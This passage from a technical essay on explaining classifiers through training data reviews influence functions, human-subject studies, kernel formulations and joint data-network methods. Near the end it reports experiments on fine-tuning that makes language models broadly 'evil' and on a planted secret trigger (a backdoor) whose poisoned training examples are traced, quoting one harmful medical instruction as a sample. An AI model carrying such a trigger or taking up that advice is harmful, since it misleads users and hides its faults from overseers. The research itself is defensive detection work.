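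Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. They tried three influence methods and compared them with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The table gives the grammar results for their largest model and the fact results for a model trained on Wikipedia.

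| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Worse |
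| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | Worse |

The perfect score for keyword search is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions of a reflexive sentence differ only in the pronoun. The search therefore effectively looks for "himself", and a sentence containing "himself" is very likely to count as relevant. Still, keyword search lets a reader find such sentences without using gradients.

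Many of the sentences counted as misses had some connection with the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" matches a pronoun to a boy, as "The boy hurt himself" does. Sindlinger and colleagues describe the influential examples as mostly relevant, though often indirectly. That description is reasonable, but it's easy to find some connection after seeing the results. The second model had also trained on indirectly related sentences like these and still failed the test items, so they weren't enough to teach the pattern by themselves.

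Results for facts were harder to interpret. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three influence methods, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both. Someone asking why the model links Paris with France would mostly see sentences about one or the other. The scores may be poor, or the model may learn facts partly from how often each name appears. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. For rarer names, Sindlinger and colleagues had removed sentences that mentioned either entity alone, so some sentences naming only one entity may have helped teach the fact. Removing all this text lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which left 261 facts to trace.

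Of the top sentences for facts, 22% were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." (this group overlaps with the others). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their own precaution against misfits. They had rescaled every gradient to the same length, much as RelatIF does, so a single name in a very short text counted for far more than the same name in a long one.

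They used one seed per model size and chose properties they expected to depend on identifiable sentences. Behaviour with more scattered causes would probably be harder to trace.

### The same test on a classifier

This design would suit classifiers well. For the husky, we could retrain on photographs in which half the images of each species show snow, check that the answer changes to "husky", and count how many of the original classifier's most influential photographs show snow. That count should be compared with 50%, which a random ranking would score because half of the original photographs show snow.

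Even a correct attribution might score no better. In the toy version, TracIn credited only ten photographs, and five of them (50%) showed snow, although the scores accurately describe how each photograph affected the prediction. Influential examples can be irrelevant even when the calculation is correct.

In the language models, ranking training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and for words that need a negative. The ranking had to compare the correct sentence with an incorrect one. Someone explaining a language model's answer may not have a suitable incorrect sentence, but this comparison should be easy to apply to a classifier, which always has other classes to compare with, such as "husky" when the answer is "wolf".

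### A simulator in place of a person

One common test of understanding is whether a person can predict what a model will do. Guo and colleagues, who sped up influence functions with FastIF, ran a version of this test with a second model, the simulator, in place of the person. They trained the simulator on the same sentence pairs as the first model, but with the first model's predictions in place of the labels. They then trained it a little further on examples that had been influential for one test prediction, and measured whether it got better at predicting the first model's answer.

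The simulator generally improved after training on influential examples, and by more than after training on random ones. The helpful examples improved it when the first model's answer was correct, and the harmful ones did when the answer was wrong. The main results cover four test examples, with ten training examples of each type tried per test example.

Guo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can serve as explanations, but their test is close to circular. An influence function estimates how extra training on an example would change a model's loss, and the simulator is a near-copy of the model that is then given that extra training. Its improvement is good evidence that the scores also apply to a similar network. But a person who reads an example does not take a gradient step on it, so the result is little evidence that people would understand the model any better.

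### Experiments with people

Adebayo and colleagues studied unknown spurious correlations in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw highlighted pixels, concept scores, ranked training examples or only the predictions, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. Ranked training examples did not help participants, with or without a warning. Only concept scores helped, and only when participants had been warned and the cue was visible.

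Similar training examples have done better in an easier task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public judged whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three closest training photographs from the class the classifier had named. At least 30 people used each type of explanation, and the table gives their average accuracy.

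| Extra information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three closest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people the closest photographs worked significantly better than showing them Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but significantly worse than giving no explanation on dog breeds. Two thirds of the labels in the dog collection were wrong, partly because it included photographs altered to fool the classifier. A person who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, which is higher than any of the groups judging dogs scored.

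These photographs were neighbours, not influential examples, and they may have helped people for reasons that had little to do with the classifier. Three photographs of lorikeets show what the bird looks like, which helps a person check the label "lorikeet" without learning why the classifier chose it. With dogs, three photographs of a similar but wrong breed may make a wrong label more convincing.

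Two further experiments tested examples chosen by methods other than influence. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), measured how well people predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations. One of the five methods, which compares an input with typical cases, helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input, for both text and tables. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022), 41 participants estimated how similar a model would rate two inputs. Typical examples helped them significantly less than analogies or a full breakdown by features.

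### How network explanations compare

Explanations of the network have had little more success in similar experiments. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers tried to predict how a classifier would label film reviews. Their accuracy was 68% when LIME chose the highlighted words, 69% when the network's own attention scores did, and 75% when the words were chosen at random, but none of the differences was significant. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the predictions and explanations change, but they still predicted new cases only slightly better than chance, even for a linear model. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), Dinu, Bigham and Kolter used a placebo explanation as a control and found that feature scores were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions.

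Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested how much the best possible heat map could help. They trained one classifier to detect buses and trains, and another on wrongly labelled photographs, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. People with machine learning experience had to choose which classifier was more likely to be right about each photograph. They scored 67.8% without explanations and 75.6% with artificial heat maps designed to give away the answer. The gain was not statistically significant in this small sample. More of the people with the artificial maps described the faulty classifier's response to other vehicles (42%, compared with 17%), but they didn't manage to use what they had noticed.

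Explanations can also distract people. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the classifier's answer. The simplest pattern was that the answer stayed negative for photographs without a bus or train. Five in six participants who saw no explanations described this pattern, compared with one in eight who saw ordinary heat maps.

In contrast, highlighting the snow in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did help students see what was wrong with the classifier, but the classifier had a single fault that anyone could recognise once they saw it. None of these studies shows a clear general advantage for network explanations over examples, and the tasks differ too much to rank the two.

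*CoAX* (2026) asked 335 people to predict classifiers' decisions about wine, income and forest cover. This is a suitable test of understanding, but the explanations scored input features, not training examples. Of all these experiments, only that of Adebayo and colleagues gave people training examples ranked by influence and measured their judgement. One negative result from one task is weak evidence that such rankings are useless, and there is even less evidence that they help.

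### What developers ask for

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who used or built machine learning systems in fields such as health and recruitment. None of them had heard of data attribution. Those who only used the systems generally had no interest in the training data, or no time for it, while developers spent much of their effort on it. The interviewees all worked with these systems, so we can't infer from their lack of interest whether someone refused a loan would want to see the training data.

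Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. In a mock debugging tool, each participant looked at a misclassified bird and a misclassified credit application, and chose how the tool should select training examples. Across the two tasks, 39% of the choices were for examples that mattered most when given extra weight, 38% when removed, and 23% when relabelled. People's preferences depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For instance, someone who suspected the photographs were too alike wanted to add data rather than remove it.

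No participant chose to see a single example, the setting that matches a leave-one-out effect. Ten examples, the most the tool allowed, made up 64% of the choices. Participants said that a group gave a better overview and let them check their suspicions. A group also makes it easier to rule out wrong guesses. A tiger alone might suggest that stripes mattered, but a tiger, a lynx and a bear together do not.

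The survey measured preferences, and some participants picked whichever setting raised the model's accuracy most. People can also prefer explanations that don't help them. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants rated combined explanations among the best, but those explanations did not clearly improve the participants' predictions.

### Describing the whole dataset

Scoring individual examples may be the wrong way to use the training data in many of these cases. In the training data for Im and colleagues' faulty classifier, the photographs labelled as buses or trains contained only other vehicles. Participants had to work this out from predictions and heat maps, but a single page of those photographs would probably have shown them the fault.

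The developers whom Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed often described faults of this broader kind, such as missing entries, outdated records, measurements in the wrong unit, and training data that no longer resembled the cases their model had to handle. If somebody entered a whole column in metres instead of centimetres, a list of the ten records that most influenced one prediction is an indirect way to discover the error.

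Prototypes are examples that summarise a dataset or one of its classes. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods choose them without using the model. A few prototypes of the wolf class would all show snow, and a few of the husky class would show none. But prototypes leave out unusual examples. A short list of typical patients from Koh and Liang's hospital records would be unlikely to include the four children. Barshan and colleagues cite work that addresses this problem by adding "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

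In the husky example, a count of the photographs with snow would be clearer than any ranking. But it would describe only the data, so a reader would still have to change a photograph's background to confirm that the classifier uses the snow. None of the experiments above tested whether descriptions like this help people predict a model's output.

### When outsiders cannot see the data

All these explanations require the training data, which people outside the company that built a classifier usually don't have. They may lack the trained network as well. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies what outsiders can do if they have the data but not the network. They train a substitute network on the same data and calculate attribution scores for the substitute.

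This worked when the substitute was from the same family of architectures as the original, even if their sizes differed. It failed with a different architecture, even when the outsider could send inputs to the original and train the substitute to imitate its answers. A lender can therefore prevent this kind of analysis by revealing nothing about its classifier's design. Even a good substitute comes from a different training run, so its scores may not explain why the lender's classifier refused a particular applicant.

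Zhang, Deng and colleagues also got useful scores from untrained networks. That could save a lot of computing, for example when choosing data before training begins. But it is also a reason for caution when using scores as explanations, because scores from an untrained network can't reflect anything the network learned. Some of what attribution methods measure must come from the data and the architecture alone.

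Attribution isn't possible without the training data, since there are no examples to score. An outsider can try to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, a task called membership inference, but that doesn't show how the record affected the classifier. Zhang, Deng and colleagues don't address cases where the training data is unavailable, partly because they expect new laws to make it more open. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary might reveal that a source was missing or one-sided, but it doesn't contain the individual records that attribution needs. The requirement also wouldn't cover a lender's own credit classifier, which is not a general-purpose model.

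Explaining the network can require much less access than explaining its training data. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider could use it by submitting altered loan applications. But an applicant would need the lender's cooperation to find out whether a mistaken training record contributed to a refusal.

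## Explanations that join data and network

Training examples affect a prediction only by changing the network's weights, so one calculation could in principle trace their effect through the weights to the prediction. Several researchers have built such explanations. Unless these joint explanations reveal something that explaining the data alone or the network alone does not, they do not support the claim that both kinds of explanation are needed.

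### A prediction as a sum over training examples

A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training examples, using a measure of similarity called a kernel, and adds up the results with a coefficient for each example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network trained in very small steps has nearly the same form:

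y(x) ≈ y₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here y(x) is the trained network's output for input x, y₀(x) is its output before training, and the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ measures how strongly the loss pushed the output for xᵢ upwards, on average over training.

To derive the formula, we follow the output for x through training. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which contains one term per training example. That term is the slope of the loss with respect to the example's output, multiplied by the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The output for x then changes by its own gradient times the movement of the weights. So each example contributes in proportion to a dot product of two gradients, and adding these up over the whole of training gives the kernel:

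K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x; w(t)) · ∇y(xᵢ; w(t)) dt

For the toy husky classifier, the gradient of the "wolf" total is the list of features, so the similarity of two photographs is the dot product of their features. The husky in the snow has a similarity of 2 to each wolf in snow with a husky's face, −2 to each husky on bare ground with a wolf's face, and 0 to every other photograph. After one training step, the contributions are therefore the same as TracIn's credits, and the ten photographs with misleading faces account for the whole total of 0.25.

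This sum can't replace the network, because the network determines the similarities. Suppose the architecture doubled the face feature before applying its weight. The husky's similarity to a wolf in snow with a wolf's face would then be −3 instead of 0, and its similarity to a husky on bare ground with a husky's face would be 3. The 30 typical photographs would now count against "wolf", and the total would be −0.5, so the same photographs would produce the answer "husky". In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the weights at each moment of training, so calculating the similarities requires running the network at many stages of training.

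Domingos describes kernel machines as simply memorising the data, and concludes that a deep network's weights are effectively training examples laid on top of one another. That description can mislead. The toy classifier fits the formula perfectly, but nobody could recover the training photographs from its two weights.

The proof requires a differentiable model and loss, and training steps so small that the weights follow a smooth curve. Domingos also acknowledges that, unlike in ordinary kernel machines, the coefficients aᵢ depend on the input x, so an example's coefficient can change from one test photograph to the next.

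In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that the step sizes used in practice cause significant error in the formula. Their version is exact for steps of any size. Within each step, it holds the training examples' gradients fixed and averages the new input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights. They also obtained coefficients that don't depend on the new input by taking the logarithms of the class probabilities as the output and starting from a network that gives every input the same answer.

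### Dividing a prediction among weights, examples and steps

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact formula to the AdamW update rule. Each dot product of gradients is a sum with one term per weight, so keeping the terms separate assigns every contribution to one weight, one training example and one training step. The network's output is the sum of all these contributions, the initial output and the effect of weight decay. An analyst can also add up only some of the contributions, for example to find how much one layer contributed during the first hundred steps.

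For a network with a million weights, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, the full list has ten trillion contributions to each output, so in practice people have to add up groups of them before storing anything.

Eichin and colleagues first checked whether the summed contributions reproduce a model's predictions. They tested two image classifiers and a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder when a sum is divided by 113). When they averaged the new input's gradient over 10 points per step, the sums reproduced 74.8% of the transformer's predictions and more than 99% of the image classifiers'. With 100 points, the sums reproduced every prediction.

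They then used the contributions to decide which weights to keep in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. After removing between 70% and 99% of the weights without retraining, they got accuracy similar to that of a standard method that retrains after each round of removals. Their pruned network's outputs also stayed closer to the original network's than the standard method's did.

The addition network fitted its training sums almost perfectly by about step 800 but did not answer all new sums correctly until step 1,939, a delay called grokking. The contributions suggested that the middle layers had found a general method first and that the outer layers then adjusted to it. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and the layer after it into a network with otherwise random weights, which then learned to answer new sums within 200 steps. They also found that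 training sums influenced each other in a repeating pattern. The influence was strongest at first between sums whose answers differed by a multiple of 2, and the pattern later stretched to longer cycles. Earlier work that examined the network alone had already found waves of the same kind and explained the arithmetic, but the joint explanation added the order in which the layers and cycles developed.

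For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the researchers had 37 saved checkpoints but not the full training data. They trained each checkpoint for one step on a fresh batch of similar text and divided up the resulting change in loss with an error of less than 0.01%. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers, and afterwards the balance shifted towards the attention layers. This describes how the network was developing, but it can't trace the finished model to its training text.

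The contributions poorly predicted the effect of changing the training data. For a network that sorted photographs into two classes, their linear datamodeling score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. On MNIST, TRAK did better than the contributions except when only one example in a thousand was missing. Eichin and colleagues reply that the test measures the average over training runs, while their contributions describe a single run. They also say their method isn't designed to give causal explanations.

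The classifier with one threshold and the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how an exact sum can fail to be a causal explanation. Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 100 steps the threshold is 4, of which the 10 contributed 16 and the other three values −12. After 1,000 steps the threshold is still 4, but the contributions are 151 and −147. They grow for as long as training continues, because each value still moves the threshold at every step even when the movements cancel. Both sums are exact, but neither gives the effect of removing the 10 and retraining, which lowers the threshold by 2 in both cases.

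### Marking the part of a training photograph that mattered

An explanation that joins data and network is easier to follow when it is a picture. Bacha and George first score each training photograph by the cosine between its gradient and the test photograph's gradient. They then calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the training photograph would affect the score, and make a map highlighting the pixels with the largest effect. To reduce noise, they average the map over many slightly altered copies of the photograph. Koh and Liang had made a similar calculation to find alterations that would make a classifier fail, but not to explain its predictions.

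The region highlighted in a training photograph depends on the test photograph. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map marked the person if the test photograph showed a person, and the dog if it showed a dog. An ordinary heat map doesn't connect the test photograph to the training photograph, and a ranking of training photographs doesn't show which part of each one mattered.

This helped explain why the network had classified a sheep as a dog. Two training photographs contributed most to the mistake. One showed a dalmatian, which looked a little like the sheep, and the other showed a dog and a sheep together. A person couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the dog or the sheep in the second photograph had contributed to the mistake, but the map marked the dog.

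Bacha and George also tested the maps quantitatively, using 50 test photographs from CIFAR-10 and 20 influential photographs for each. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of each influential photograph's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one more step. The loss on the test photograph fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The difference was no longer significant when they kept 70% of the pixels.

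However, the influential photographs in this test came from a set the network had never trained on. The test therefore measures what one further training step would do, not how earlier training produced the prediction. Random pixels are also a weak baseline. An ordinary heat map of the same photograph would probably mark the main object too, and Bacha and George don't report how well one would have done.

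A further experiment added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training photographs of dogs. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships with a square as dogs, and the maps of the training photographs concentrated more on the square. But the square was visible in the test photographs of these ships, so heat maps of those photographs might have revealed it too.

The sheep and cow classifier with the red square is a better case for joining the two kinds of explanation, because the square was missing from the misclassified photographs. The map showed that the square mattered more than the sheep in the most influential training photographs. A person who saw the ranking could have tested for this by pasting a red square onto a photograph of a cow. The joint explanation was quicker to read, but someone using the two kinds one after the other would probably have found this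 fault too.

### Tracing a part of the network to its data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training data cause a known part of a network to form. They studied language models, which are classifiers in that they choose the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Most of their experiments concern induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

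They changed the influence function to count only the weights inside one head, and replaced its test loss with a measure of how well that head continued random repeated sequences. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they scored every training sample from the period in which the head formed. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores.

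They then retrained the models. When they ignored the selected samples during training, the heads formed later or more weakly, and when they inserted extra copies, the heads formed sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Stricter control samples, matched to the selected ones for repeated word sequences, type of text and unpredictability, also had a weaker effect than the selected samples.

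Many of the selected samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, data tables, and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues had another language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score (the attention that the head gives to the right earlier token) from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Both results used patterns from the smallest model's samples. Patterns from the largest model's own samples raised its score only to 0.521.

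Chen and colleagues' other results don't support their claim that the selected samples are necessary for the heads to develop. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without those samples. The score also rose when a random 95% of the samples in one stretch of training were ignored. The selected samples affect how fast the heads form, but nearly all the text contributes something to whether they form. The classifier likewise learned the snow rule from the husky photographs collectively.

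Of all the joint methods, the one that explains why a network contains an induction head best supports the claim that both kinds of explanation are needed. The network explanation covers what the head does and which weights belong to it, and the data explanation covers what made it form. Someone who only wants to know how the head works can still ignore the data.

The experiment also used data to test a claim about the network. Researchers had long suspected that induction heads help language models use earlier text, mostly because the heads and this ability develop together. When Chen and colleagues sped up or delayed the heads' development, the models' ability to use earlier text changed in the same direction. They acknowledge that repetitive text might have improved that ability by some other route. They also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but only to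 rank the samples, without retraining.

### Asking which data strengthened a concept

An influence function usually estimates how each training example affects the loss on a particular answer, and the most influential examples may match the answer's wording more than its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the loss, using instead the strength of a concept inside the network. This strength is v · a(x), where v is a direction that represents the concept, like those that concept probes find, and a(x) is the list of activations at one layer. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, whatever words the answer uses.

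They tested this on the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic. Training on narrow faults like these can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Another language model scored how "evil" the answers were, from 0 to 100.

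Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. For the "evil" score in Qwen, Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about 1, and the model trained on the selected examples scored around ten times as high.

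Much simpler methods were often nearly as good. The simplest, the vector filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, without using gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for the ordinary influence function, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. But the filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, whose connection with "evil" is far from obvious.

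However, the filter did best on a collection of real conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues trained the model on only the 5% that the filter rated safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for "evil".

These results show that knowing something about the network can improve a search through the data. They are weaker evidence that tracing the data's effect on the weights is necessary, because the vector filter works without doing so. The worst examples are also easy for a reader to spot. One tells a patient with diabetes to skip every third dose of insulin, and a language model asked to check the data would probably have flagged it.

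In a smaller experiment, Kowal and colleagues studied a fault that is harder to spot. They trained a model with 33 million weights to behave normally unless its input contained a secret trigger, which made it produce hostile text. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and found the new ones without using the trigger. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. On a scale where 1 means every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, the best features scored 0.946.

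Without the trigger, earlier attribution methods had found poisoned examples much less reliably. Here, researchers used the network explanation as a starting point and the data explanation to identify the cause. This supports using both, although the comparison relied on separate collections of clean and poisoned text. A developer who suspects a hidden fault usually has one collection and doesn't know which examples to separate.

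### Building explanations into training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) argues that trying to explain an ordinary network after training is a mistake. Its authors work at the company Guide Labs and include Julius Adebayo, who led the work on the label-shuffling test. The paper points out that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in it pushes a network to divide its calculations into units that people understand, or to respond sensibly when an analyst hides part of the input. Analysts who try to explain the finished network are therefore looking for structures that may never have formed.

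They also argue that such explanations can be arbitrary even when they are accurate. Training can produce many networks that perform equally well but work differently, and explanations of the same prediction may contradict each other from one network to another. The explanation people get then depends on which of these networks training happened to produce.

Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model's final stage calculates the score of each possible token as a sum:

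score = contributions from individual concepts + an unexplained remainder

The model also trains on text with hidden words, so its training data includes inputs like those an analyst creates by removing a word. The concept module makes up 4% of the weights. The model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

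This is good evidence that a model can expose more of its workings without becoming much weaker. The argument about arbitrary explanations is less convincing. If one husky classifier relies on snow and another on the animal's face, their explanations differ because the classifiers differ, and both can be right. The argument is stronger when several explanations fit the same network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites one such problem, that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features in the same model.

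A shared library of concepts makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but it doesn't make them agree. Two versions of Steerling-8B could still give the same answer for different reasons. Data explanations have the same problem, since the most influential examples can change with the random seed.

Steerling-8B offers a kind of data explanation. To answer the question "Where is the output coming from?", it retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to that of the output. The Guide Labs team states that this measures similarity, not causation, and makes no claim about what would happen without those passages. In the threshold classifier, the training value most similar to the test value did not decide the prediction.
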